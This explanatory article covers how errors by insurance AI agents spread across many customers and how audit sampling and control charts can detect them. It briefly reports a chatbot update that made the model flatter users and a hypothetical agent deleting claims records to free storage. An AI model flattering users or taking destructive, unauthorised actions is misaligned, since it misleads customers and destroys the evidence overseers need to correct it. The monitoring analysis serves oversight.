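# Errors by insurance AI agents that reach many customers before detection, and the monitoring meant to catch them

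## What AI agents do in policy and claims work

Much of an insurer's daily work is keeping records of whom and what each policy covers, what the customer owes, and what happened when a roof leaked or a car hit a wall. For decades clerks and claims handlers did this with software that followed fixed rules. Since 2025 some large insurers have begun to hand parts of the work to AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own. These agents are usually built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language.

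One AI agent can serve all of an insurer's callers. If it misreads an exclusion, it may do so for all of them, whereas a claims handler who misreads it gets only their own cases wrong. A mistake that repeats across many cases because they share a source, such as a model, an instruction or a data feed, is a common-cause error. Many of these mistakes are also silent errors, meaning that nothing crashes and the wrong outcome looks like normal work. How much harm they do depends first on when they occur in the life of a policy or claim.

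### The life of a policy

A motor or home policy begins with a quote, which the insurer's software calculates from facts the customer supplies, such as the drivers' ages and the car's overnight address, or the age of the house and the cost of rebuilding it. A wrong entry changes the premium immediately. It can also affect a claim years later, when a claims handler finds that the application misdescribed the risk and the customer has to show whose mistake it was.

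The next step is underwriting review, in which the insurer decides whether to take the risk and on what terms. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) sorts applications for small-business policies into three pathways (accept, reject, or refer to a human), and home and motor insurers work in much the same way. Insurers call it straight-through processing when an application passes from start to finish with no human decision. An error at this stage can deny a customer the policy or put the household in a more expensive class.

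A policy record needs a mid-term change when the customer buys another car, a child starts to drive, or the family moves. The dangerous failure is to confirm the change to the customer without making it. A customer who hears "your new car is covered" has no reason to check, pays a slightly wrong premium, and learns of the gap only after a crash.

At renewal, typically every six or twelve months, the insurer recalculates the price and carries the old record forward, including any mistakes in it. Either side can cancel a policy, and cancellation is where a single wrong entry can do the most harm. An insurer normally has to send notice before cancelling for non-payment, but a household can still lose all its cover if its payment is credited to the wrong account or the notice goes to an old address.

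### The life of a claim

A claim starts with the first notice of loss, the call or online form in which the customer reports what happened. Callers tend to underestimate how much the date, place and cause matter. For example, many home policies cover a burst pipe but exclude a river flood, even though the damage may look the same. The coverage check compares these facts with the policy to determine whether it was in force that day, whether it covers the cause and whether an exclusion applies.

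Valuation determines the amount of the loss. If repairs cost $4,000 and the policy has a $500 deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears, the correct payment is $3,500. If the record wrongly lists a $1,000 deductible, the customer receives $3,000, and a customer who has forgotten the policy's terms will probably accept it. After valuation, the insurer pays or denies the claim. A customer who disagrees can ask the insurer to review the decision, complain to a regulator or ombudsman, or go to court. A successful appeal corrects only that customer's claim, and other claims with the same error stay uncorrected unless someone looks for them.

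The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, has drafted a questionnaire for examiners. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* uses the term "direct consumer impact" for systems whose output can decide eligibility, premiums, claim denials or settlements. Internal analytics and back-office tools mostly fall outside this category. First notice of loss is harder to classify, because recording the facts of a claim decides nothing by itself, but every later decision depends on them.

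### What makes a system an agent

The same questionnaire contains the working definition of an agent in US insurance regulation. It defines agentic AI as a system that can "pursue objectives across multiple steps" without needing a person to step in at each one. The system may take in information, choose the next step, act through a tool or a connection to other software, check the result and adjust. Twelve states began piloting the questionnaire in March 2026, and the NAIC aims to adopt it at its autumn meeting, according to NAIC minutes.

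The NAIC separately grades how much a system takes part in a decision. "Support" means the system supplies information without suggesting a decision. "Augmentation" means it suggests an answer to a person, who then decides. "Automation" means no human intervenes. In a claim for storm damage, a support tool might display the relevant policy clause, an augmenting tool might recommend a payment of $3,500, and an automated system would send the money.

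Agents are not always at the automated end of this scale. An agent can work through ten steps and then leave the decision to a person, while a very simple program can pay claims with nobody watching. The draft questionnaire includes a question about the level of involvement of each high-risk model, but its basic inventory counts generative and agentic models in one column, so it doesn't distinguish a tool that drafts letters from an agent that changes policy records.

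Agents also differ from the older software around them. A homeowner might write in an application, "we let out the basement some weekends". A fixed rule reacts only if somebody has ticked the box for paying guests. A predictive scoring model may use patterns in past data to estimate the risk of a claim, but it too uses only the fields it receives. A language model can connect the sentence to the underwriting guide's passage on short-term letting. An agent built around that model can also look up the passage, find that the number of nights is missing, query another data source, and then reject the application or refer it.

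These approaches often work side by side. Richardson and colleagues write that a rule engine suits known logic once the facts are clear, and a language model helps when the facts are buried in messy text. They compared three language-model systems on synthetic applications for business owners' policies: a single model, a model that could retrieve passages from the underwriting guide, and a multi-agent version that also checked outside data and worked through the rules step by step. The multi-agent version did best, and gained most where information was missing or a decision took several steps. This evidence about agents comes from synthetic applications and the researchers' own design. They also list ways a multi-agent system can fail: agents may pass each other inconsistent context, one agent's error can cascade into the next, and the same input may not always produce the same result.

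An agent's errors are harder to trace to a common cause than a fixed rule's. A wrong rule fails on every case that meets its conditions, and a programmer can find the faulty line of code. An agent may fail only on certain phrasings, or only when one lookup returns nothing, so the affected customers' records have less in common.

### What insurers had deployed by late 2026

Nearly all public figures on these systems come from the insurers or their suppliers. The clearest example of an agent that deals directly with customers is the claim assistant from Travelers, a large US property insurer. The company launched it in February for people who phone to report car damage (Travelers, 2026). The assistant answers questions about the policy, helps the caller decide whether to file, takes the details and submits the claim. It then moves the customer to an online service for photographs, appraisals,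 repairs and rental cars. Callers can ask for a human specialist at any point.

According to OpenAI (2026), which supplies the underlying model, the assistant expanded from eight states to the whole country within two months, and by June between 85 and 90 per cent of the customers who used it completed their filing through it. OpenAI does not give the number of calls, but it reports that Travelers had more than 1.5 million claims in the previous year across all types of insurance, and that a catastrophe can bring over 100,000 in a few days.

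A completion rate is a poor guide to accuracy. A call counts as complete even if the assistant records the wrong cause of loss, or describes the cover wrongly and the customer files anyway. Errors are harder to detect when a caller is wrongly told that the policy will not pay and hangs up without filing a claim, because there is no denial to appeal and no payment to audit. Intake also has fewer people around it than before. Carrier Management (2026) reported the chief executive as saying that automation was making the claims call centres leaner.

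Allianz, the German insurance group, uses AI agents in its Project Nemo to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. The project started in Australia in July 2025. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how seven agents process a claim for 250 dollars. A planner agent starts the work and a cyber agent watches over data security. A coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent looks for a matching storm, a fraud agent searches for warning signs, and a payout agent works out the amount. An audit agent then summarises the others' decisions for an employee, who makes the payment decision. The agents' work takes less than five minutes.

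In the NAIC's terms this is augmentation, even though the system is clearly agentic. The protection from the final step depends on what the employee looks at. An employee who reads only the summary will see the coverage agent's mistake presented as a finding, written up by another part of the same system. Allianz's accounts differ in emphasis. The article on Nemo states that a person makes every payout decision, whereas Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, describes escalating potential rejections to experienced handlers and using dashboards to compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes.

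That second article also reports that fully automated processing handled 49.7 per cent of claims in German pet insurance in 2025. Software reads the invoice, AI models check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy data, and uncertain cases go to staff. Allianz does not describe this system as agentic, and it looks much more like conventional automation that uses machine learning. So at this one company, the agents make recommendations for people to decide on, while the simpler system settles about half the claims in its line with no human decision.

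Allstate, another large US insurer, uses AI in sales and service. In April 2026 its chief executive, Tom Wilson, told analysts that an AI system was selling one product in three states and "closing policies", CIO Dive (2026) reported. That summer the company was still building a larger platform, ALLIE, from eight components, each made of several agents meant for reuse across the business. One component would handle all customer interactions. By November, Wilson said ALLIE had grown to handle "millions of service calls", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026). The quoted statement does not specify the period or whether the calls ended in answers or in changes to policy records. Hemenway (2026), in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*, adds that a service agent called Ask Allstate already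 takes customers' inquiries and that a personal assistant, able to deal with other companies' assistants, should follow early in 2027. Allstate's public statements describe no human sign-off for any of this. Reusing agents saves money, but a fault in one shared agent can affect several departments at once.

A fault in a supplier's agent can spread further still, because one supplier may serve many companies. Liberate sells agents that answer calls, emails and texts for insurers and brokers. *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that, by the vendor's own count, these agents handle more than 3.5 million voice transactions a month for over 70 companies, or roughly 115,000 a day. Liberate's chief executive, Amrish Singh, said that its AI holds no licence and therefore may not quote prices. It collects data, and a licensed person verifies the information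 before the policy takes effect. The AI answers only if the system's confidence passes a threshold, typically "in the higher 90s"; otherwise a human takes the call. The threshold does not stop wrong answers given with high confidence.

Other deployments stay further from the customer. State Farm's work with OpenAI gives its own agents and employees better tools, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026), so that work counts as support or augmentation. But PYMNTS's trade overview, *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants*, describes systems that can in many cases trigger payments, document requests or customer notices.

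### The wider shift from reading to acting

An agent's tools determine whether it can do damage by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has tracked such tools across the whole economy. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that connects agents to outside software. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

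Over those 16 months, action tools' share of total use rose from 27 to 65 per cent. (The AI Security Institute's own summary puts the starting point at 24 per cent.) Tools that move money grew faster. Developers publish such tools in packages called servers. The institute's *How are AI Agents used?* counts 46 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Many deal in cryptocurrency, where a payment may be impossible to reverse.

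None of this measures how insurers use agents. Software development and other IT work accounted for 90 per cent of downloads, and Stein counted downloads as use because Stein could not observe whether anyone ran the tools. An insurer's private link between an agent and its claims system would not appear in public repositories. The study does show that components for building agents that can take actions and make payments are now plentiful. It also points to a source of common-cause error that no single insurer controls. Many agents run on the same few language models, so a failure in a widely used model passes to every agent built on it.

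### What becomes public when an agent goes wrong

The companies' accounts of these systems include processing times, completion rates and call volumes, but no error rates or counts of customers who received a wrong answer. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's bad advice involves an airline. Hinton recounts that in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong fare information that its website chatbot gave one customer, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In September 2026, the insurance comparison site Insurify blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, saying that Muse's results dropped limits, deductibles, discounts and eligibility details from quotes. Insurify's complaint concerned a repeated fault in what shoppers saw, but the agent was acting for consumers, and Hinton's report doesn't give the number of people affected.

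Insurers have several reasons to keep such errors quiet. Admitting one could invite lawsuits, and Singh told Hinton that the industry has not yet settled who pays for an agent's mistake. Insurers' answers to examiners on the NAIC questionnaire, including how they find and resolve errors, stay confidential. US securities rules require listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents, but an agent's misreading of a policy would not ordinarily count as one.

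An outage at Allstate in late November 2026 illustrates how little a company may say even about a failure that everyone can see. Hemenway (2026), in *Allstate*, reported more than a week of disruption to email, phones, payments, quoting and claims. The company announced that "virtually all" customer support services were working again and gave no further information. The report does not link the outage to AI. Customers and agents noticed the outage within hours or days because they could not log in, but a silent error gives them no such signal. The insurer may not know of the error either, so a lack of published cases would be weak evidence that few have occurred.

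## How one error becomes thousands: the calculation

The damage from a silent error depends on how often it occurs and how long it runs:

wrong outcomes = extra errors per day × (detection delay + containment time)

Extra errors are those above the number the insurer would have made anyway. Detection delay is the time from the first wrong outcome until someone recognises the problem. Containment time runs from then until the wrong outcomes stop, including the days staff spend finding the cause and agreeing to switch the system off.

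A hypothetical insurer makes 2,000 claim decisions a day, 20 of them wrong. A vendor then updates the language model behind the insurer's claims agent. The agent starts making more errors on burst-pipe claims, which make up 100 of the daily decisions, and nothing else changes.

| | Decisions a day | Wrong before the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst-pipe claims | 100 | 1 | 60 |
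| All other claims | 1,900 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 2,000 | 20 | 79 |

The overall error rate rises from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. Managers see payments, denials, complaints and whatever cases their reviewers happen to check, but nobody at the insurer sees these rates directly. The agent makes 59 extra wrong decisions a day, so if the errors continue for 90 days, the total is 59 × 90 = 5,310. If someone noticed after a week and needed five more days to stop the agent, the total would be 59 × 12 = 708.

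A human claims handler who had the same misreading and decided 20 claims a day would handle about one burst-pipe claim a day and make roughly 53 extra wrong decisions in the same 90 days.

The relation assumes a steady rate, which is rare in insurance. A hard freeze could bring 1,000 burst-pipe claims in one day, and the faulty agent would get 590 more of them wrong than it would have before the fault. The relation also leaves out how long each customer waits. If the insurer corrects every error on day 90, the affected customers will have waited 45 days on average, or about 239,000 customer-days in total. Halving the delay halves both the number of affected customers and their average wait, so the total waiting time falls to a quarter.

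### Errors that build up in one customer's file

Suppose a family replaces its car and tells the insurer. The agent adds the new car but leaves the old one on the policy. The premium jumps, the family's bank declines the automatic payment, and the billing software sends a notice and then cancels the policy. Two months later the family has a crash, and the coverage check finds no policy in force, so the insurer denies the claim. Every step after the agent's error followed correctly from the record.

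Eduardo (2026), in *From Data to Wisdom*, traces a similar chain through a hypothetical agent that reviews medical claims. The agent misreads a scanned invoice, which leads to the wrong procedure code and then to a wrong reimbursement or a fraud flag. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how agents generally reuse an early mistake in later steps as if it were correct, so the result can be internally consistent and still wrong. A reviewer who checks only the last step will probably approve it.

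The usual way to estimate this risk is to multiply the probabilities that each step is right. If each of N steps has probability p of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all N are right is p^N. At 99 per cent a step, ten steps give about 90 per cent and twenty give about 82 per cent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chance drops below one half at 69 steps. At the same 99 per cent a step, an insurer that handles 2,000 ten-step files a day would have about 190 files a day with at least one mistake.

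Errors are only approximately independent, though, and agents in tests have done both better and worse than independence predicts. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, gave 19 language models chains of up to 20 linked tasks in simulated business software. Multiplying the success rates on the single tasks gave a predicted completion rate of 41 per cent for the 20-task chains, but the models completed 74 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain could pass despite an error in an intermediate task that did not affect the final result. The rest plausibly arises because a model that copes with the early tasks in a given simulated environment tends to cope with the later ones too.

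Other results suggest more compounding. Wang and colleagues cite a test of a coding agent in which 90.5 per cent of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2 per cent did after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain some of that difference, since they make both the first failure and the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) adds that accuracy per step changes over a long task and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

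Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much such corrections can matter. Each step has a 3 per cent chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5 per cent chance per step of ruining the task for good. With no recovery, about 10 per cent of tasks survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25 per cent chance per step of catching and repairing the error, about 60 per cent survive. The percentages are invented, but they show why an insurer should care whether an agent rechecks the record as well as how often it makes errors.

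The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model" and finds that long tasks tend either to go well or to fail badly. None of this evidence comes from insurance. If insurance agents behave the same way, an 82 per cent success rate would mean that certain kinds of file fail repeatedly, as they would with a common-cause error, rather than that every customer runs an 18 per cent risk.

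### Errors that spread across customers

The burst-pipe error in the example comes from a model update, not from anything the insurer did. Edin Imsirovic of the insurance rating agency AM Best warned US regulators in August 2026 that a vendor's change can alter how a system behaves even if the insurer changes nothing, according to NAIC minutes. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after three days because it had made the chatbot flatter users and feed their doubts and anger, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. Users could notice that in ordinary conversation, but an update that changes how a model interprets one policy exclusion gives customers much less to notice.

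The prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives with every case, is another shared source of error. Changing a line of it can take minutes and affects every later case. Anthropic has described two faults in shared parts of its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026. In one, the company added an instruction to be less wordy on 16 April, which combined with other prompt changes to lower the quality of the code, and removed it on 20 April. The other, which lasted from 26 March to 10 April, was a bug in the software around the model. A change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour cleared it at every turn instead, which made the agent forgetful.

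These are real common-cause errors in a widely used agent, although the agent writes code and doesn't handle claims. They were hard to recognise because they and a third change affected different groups of users at different times, so the overall effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's own checks missed them because staff were using different versions from the public, the memory bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3 per cent drop in quality. An insurer that tests its agent on fresh, tidy, made-up claims could miss a fault for similar reasons.

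If the agent misreads "gradual leakage" to include a pipe that dripped overnight before it burst, the error affects every policy with that phrase, including landlord and holiday-home policies that a different department manages. A faulty data feed can also cause errors across many policies even when the agent has no fault, so testing only the agent would not reveal the problem. For example, if a weather service recorded storms in the wrong time zone, some would be dated a day late, and an agent that looks for a matching storm would reject valid claims.

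Agents can also create shared sources. Many keep a memory, a store of notes that carries over from one task to the next. Wang and colleagues note that memory can preserve a false assumption, which other agents can then reuse. No employee wrote or approved such a note, so it will not appear in the insurer's list of system changes.

Wrong decisions can also lead to more wrong decisions if an insurer lets its agent look up similar old claims to treat customers consistently. In the burst-pipe example, each day's 60 wrong decisions would become precedents for the next day, and the error rate could climb over time. The agent might keep making the mistake after the vendor had repaired the model, until someone removed the bad precedents, so containment would take longer than the repair.

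### Why a small correlation matters

People make common-cause errors too. A hundred claims handlers who learned from the same faulty manual will share its mistakes, but not uniformly, because they read it differently, some ask a supervisor, and a few ignore it. An agent that handles all the claims removes much of that variation, and a standard formula shows how much this can matter.

Let N be the number of decisions a day and p the chance that any one is wrong. The expected number of errors is Np, or 20 in the example before the update. Their variance, which measures how widely the daily count swings around that average, is:

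Var = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors on any two claims decided on the same day. If ρ is 0, an error on one claim does not change the chance of an error on another, and if ρ is 1, the day's decisions are either all right or all wrong. The formula adds each decision's own variance, p(1−p), and a shared part, ρp(1−p), for each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of decisions. The shared total therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of decisions.

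With N = 2,000, p = 1 per cent and independent errors, the variance is 19.8, and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 4 errors a day. Raising ρ to 0.01 increases the bracket from 1 to about 21 and the standard deviation to about 20. For a handler with 20 claims a day, the same ρ increases the bracket to only 1.19, so the standard deviation barely changes.

The average is still 20 errors a day, but the daily count varies much more. Independent errors would practically never reach 60 in a day. If ρ is 0.01 and daily errors follow a beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which the underlying error rate changes from day to day, about one day in twenty has 60 or more errors and about one in twenty has none. A manager who inspected the system on a quiet day could greatly overestimate its reliability.

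*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the bracketed factor to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where interviewing many people from one neighbourhood yields less information than interviewing the same number across a country. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the correlation, ρ, in seven language models by asking each to judge the same item ten times. On the main part of their test, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Those figures are much too high for the insurer's formula, because two different claims have less in common than two readings of one claim. Insurers do not publish a ρ for their own decisions, so 0.01 is an illustration.

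The formula also treats all pairs of claims alike, although a real fault affects some types of claim more than others. After the vendor's update, the agent makes errors on many burst-pipe claims at once, and again the next day, while its handling of motor claims is unchanged. A single average ρ for the whole business would hide that cluster of errors.

### Are uniform errors easier to put right?

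A defender of automation could accept all of this and still prefer the agent's errors to human ones, because they are easier to find and fix. Over the 90 days, the invented insurer decides 171,000 claims unrelated to burst pipes and gets 1,710 wrong for scattered reasons. Reviewers would have to decide about 100 of these claims again to find each error, which no insurer is likely to do. Of the 9,000 burst-pipe decisions since the update, 5,400 are wrong (including the one a day that would have been wrong anyway), so reviewers would need fewer than two fresh decisions per error. One query lists all 9,000 decisions, and one repair stops the problem. The insurer could end up compensating nearly all the customers harmed by the agent's burst-pipe error and almost none of those harmed by the scattered errors.

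By contrast, Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Risks of Thinking Machines*, an opinion piece by an insurance consultant, argues that human errors stay contained because they happen at human speed, whereas a machine's errors can reach many cases before anyone detects them. The two positions are compatible, because speed determines how many customers an error reaches, while uniformity affects how easily the insurer can find those customers afterwards.

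But the insurer can find the affected customers only if its logs are complete. They need to record which version of the model decided each claim and which prompt, clause and data it was given. Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) learned from a customer report that some of its services had stopped recording events in customers' audit logs. A second, unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alarm for a fall in the number of log entries. Even a complete log of decisions would omit callers whom the agent wrongly talked out of filing.

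Someone also has to notice a uniform error before anyone can run the query. The agent in the example still handles 40 burst-pipe claims a day correctly, and each customer who is wrongly denied sees only their own denial. The Claude Code faults lasted between four days and about two weeks, even though an unusually technical group of users was complaining about them. Homeowners have less reason to suspect a software fault and no easy way to compare their denials.

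The other condition is that the insurer can reverse the harm. This is easiest with money. If the agent underpays a customer by $500, the insurer can pay the difference later, with interest, and the customer may suffer little from the wait. But reversing an agent's actions can also go wrong. In one test that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the original action in 53 per cent of trials. An insurer that retries payments this way while compensating thousands of people could pay some of them twice.

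Some harm cannot be reversed. If a health insurer's agent wrongly refuses to authorise treatment, a patient may go without it for three months, and a later approval cannot give back that time. A driver whose policy the agent cancelled by mistake may drive uninsured without knowing it. The insurer can reinstate the policy and pay for a crash, but it may be unable to undo a fine or a suspended licence. "A sent message stays sent", as Wang and colleagues put it, and correcting a denial letter does not undo a family's decision to sell its car or borrow money because of it.

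Some reversible errors become permanent when a deadline passes. Suppose all the extra errors are denials and customers have 60 days to appeal. By day 90, the time to appeal has run out for everyone affected in the first 30 days, or 59 × 30 = 1,770 people. The insurer can waive its own deadline, but it usually cannot extend a court's.

Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, made a similar distinction at the August NAIC meeting. An employee can correct false information that a chatbot gives a customer, but can't correct the mistake of an agent that deletes the company's claims records to free up storage. The deletion would also destroy the evidence needed to find anyone else the agent had harmed. So the defence of uniform errors is strongest for logged underpayments that the insurer catches within weeks, and weak for cancelled cover and refused treatment, where even a short delay can be too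 long.

### Several insurers, one vendor

The burst-pipe update could affect more than one company. If ten insurers of the same size used the vendor's model in the same way, together they would make 590 extra wrong decisions a day, or about 53,000 in 90 days. Ten insurers with a tenth of the volume each would together make the same 5,310 extra errors in 90 days as the original insurer, but each would see only about six a day, which are easier to mistake for chance. Imsirovic told the regulators that each insurer may see only its own dependence on a provider, while a single weakness can affect many insurers at once.

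The vendor could in principle see the whole pattern and repair the model for everyone at once, but the appeals and complaints that show harm go to the insurers. Insurers need advance notice of updates and the right to test them, which Imsirovic said can be much harder to obtain than controls a company runs itself. He also told regulators that most of the insurance agents he sees are early pilots in lower-stakes roles, such as answering common questions. That limits the danger from shared agents, though perhaps not for long.

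Buying from different vendors reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made the same errors more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests the problem could grow as models improve.

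Two studies of forecasting and factual questions found the same thing with other measures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Begin, Gho and colleagues tested small open models in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) and found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. They calculate that ten copies of one model carry about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about as much as 2.2. A model from a second vendor is therefore a better check than a second copy of the first model, but its errors are still far from independent.

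Shared errors can stop a customer from going elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same pool of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, fewer than 1 per cent would have received no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent received none. Similarly, a household that one insurer's agent wrongly refuses could be refused by the next insurer if its agent reads the application in the same way. Neither insurer would have reason to suspect a mistake, since a competitor had made the same decision.

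## How fast an error can be detected: the statistics

In the burst-pipe example, the number of affected customers depended mostly on whether someone noticed the problem after a week or after three months. That delay depends on how many decisions staff check each day, which ones they choose, and how much evidence they require before raising an alarm. Statisticians worked out these trade-offs for factories and hospitals, and the same arithmetic applies to any stream of decisions that can each be judged right or wrong. Published tests on insurance agents are lacking, so the nearest evidence comes from language models answering exam-style questions.

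### Audit samples

An audit sample is a set of finished cases that a competent reviewer decides again. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, a file picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n files picked independently are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one wrong decision is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

After the vendor's update, the 60 wrong burst-pipe decisions make up 3 per cent of the 2,000 decisions made each day. If the insurer's reviewers check 20 decisions a day, the chance that a day's sample includes at least one of the wrong ones is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 per cent. If they checked only five, all from burst-pipe claims, the chance would be 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99 per cent.

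The same formula shows how little a clean sample proves. If (1 − p)^n = 0.05, then n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n files contain no errors, the error rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. A day's audit of 20 files with no errors therefore rules out only rates above about 15 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 4 per cent takes about 75 clean files, or almost four days of auditing. Even at its usual 1 per cent error rate, an insurer would find at least one error in 75 files about half the time.

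Finding one error also does not reveal a pattern. About 18 per cent of daily samples contain a wrong decision of some kind before the update, and about 55 per cent do after it. Since a wrong decision turns up every five or six days even without the update, a reviewer who finds a wrongly denied claim will probably correct the file and move on. If three reviewers each correct one burst-pipe denial in the same week, nobody may connect them, so someone has to count errors across reviewers.

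### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when the measure crosses a limit, which means the process has probably changed. The traditional version counts errors in batches of, for example, 100 files and raises an alarm if a batch has five or more. At 20 files a day, a batch takes five working days to fill, and the count restarts at zero with each new batch.

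The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates after every file. Its first major field use with yes-or-no outcomes was to track surgeons' death rates, according to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026). The insurer chooses a normal error rate, p₀, and a higher rate it wants to catch quickly, p₁. Here these are 1 and 4 per cent. Each audited file gets a score for how much better the higher rate explains the result:

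wrong decision: ln(p₁/p₀) = ln 4 ≈ +1.386

right decision: ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = ln(0.96/0.99) ≈ −0.031

The chart adds up the scores, starting from zero. The total is reset to zero whenever it would fall below, so correct files from a good year cannot offset errors from a later fault. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold, h. With h = 5 and a starting total of zero, four errors trigger the alarm if at most 17 correct files come between the first and last error, and five errors trigger it if at most 62 do. After a single error, about 45 correct files bring the total back to zero.

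A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and slower detection. At a 1 per cent error rate the score falls by 0.0166 per file on average, and at 4 per cent it rises by 0.0259. The standard approximations are:

files to a false alarm ≈ (e^h − h − 1)/0.0166 ≈ 8,600

files to detection ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h)/0.0259 ≈ 155

At 20 files a day, that means one false alarm about every 430 days and detection in just under 8 days. But these formulas assume that the total lands exactly on the threshold. Each error adds 1.386, so the total usually overshoots, and the chart behaves as though the threshold were somewhat higher. *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM* avoids this problem by treating the chart as a system that moves between a finite set of values with known probabilities. For a threshold of 5, this method gives about 14,100 files between false alarms and 175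 files to detection, or roughly 700 days and 9 days. By the ninth day, the agent has made about 520 extra wrong decisions, compared with 5,310 in the 90-day case.

Their published figures show that a threshold of about 5.73 doubles the interval between false alarms to 29,000 files and delays detection by only about a day and a half.

The average time to detect an error can mislead, because a few very long waits pull it up. Crowder (2023) uses medians for this reason in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, a report for the US weapons laboratory Sandia. Crowder simulated parts whose failure rate rises from 1 to 6 per cent, with a chart that signals after two failures within 25 parts. The chart signalled within about 30 parts in half the runs, but took more than about 100 in one run in twenty. False alarms are also irregular, so an average of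 700 days between them still leaves roughly a 12 per cent chance of one in any given 90 days.

An alarm is a reason to investigate, but there may be no lasting problem to find. When Crowder applied a chart to past data on an electronic part, it signalled after four failures in 61 parts. The problem did not persist, and the overall failure rate was 0.2 per cent.

All these figures assume that the reviewers are right. If they missed half the wrong decisions, the chart would receive an error rate of about 2 per cent instead of 4. In one of Mousavi and Reynolds's comparisons, a similar chart needed 195 files on average to detect a rise to 4 per cent and 1,102 to detect a rise to 2 per cent. At 20 files a day, ten days would become 55. (The traditional chart, with batches of 100, needed 281 files for the rise to 4 per cent.)

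The calculation also assumes that the results of successive files are independent. Mousavi and Reynolds found that a correlation of only 0.05 between successive files cut the interval between false alarms from about 29,000 files to 15,800, and a correlation of 0.20 cut it to 5,100. Results could be correlated if reviewers took files in order of arrival and several came from the same storm. Their remedy is to give less weight to an error that directly follows another. With a correlation of 0.20, such an error scores 0.11 instead of 1.386. The drawback for an insurer is that a new fault may first appear as a run of similar errors. Picking files at random from the whole day's work is a simpler way to break up most of these runs.

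### Sampling by claim type

In five days the reviewers check 100 files. After the update, about four are wrong on average, three of them among the five burst-pipe files. If the error rate were still 1 per cent for every claim type, four or more errors in 100 files would occur in about 2 per cent of weeks, and three or more in the five burst-pipe files in about one week in 100,000. So the reviewers have strong evidence of a problem by the end of the week, provided someone sorts the errors by claim type.

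Stratified sampling builds this sorting into the audit. The NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook* (2017), the manual for state insurance examiners, describes it as drawing a separate random sample from each group of interest. To estimate the overall error rate, examiners must weight each group by its share of the business. If the insurer samples five burst-pipe files and 15 others, about 16 per cent of the sample will be wrong. Weighting burst pipes at 5 per cent, their share of the business, brings the estimate back to 4 per cent.

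The table compares three plans that all use the same scores and a threshold of 5. The second plan assumes that the insurer's other claims fall into 19 types, each with 100 decisions a day.

| Files audited each day | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detection | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at random, one chart | 700 days | 9 days | 520 |
| One from each of 20 claim types, 20 charts | 700 days across all charts | 7 days | 390 |
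| Five burst-pipe files, one chart | 2,800 days | 1.3 days | 80 |

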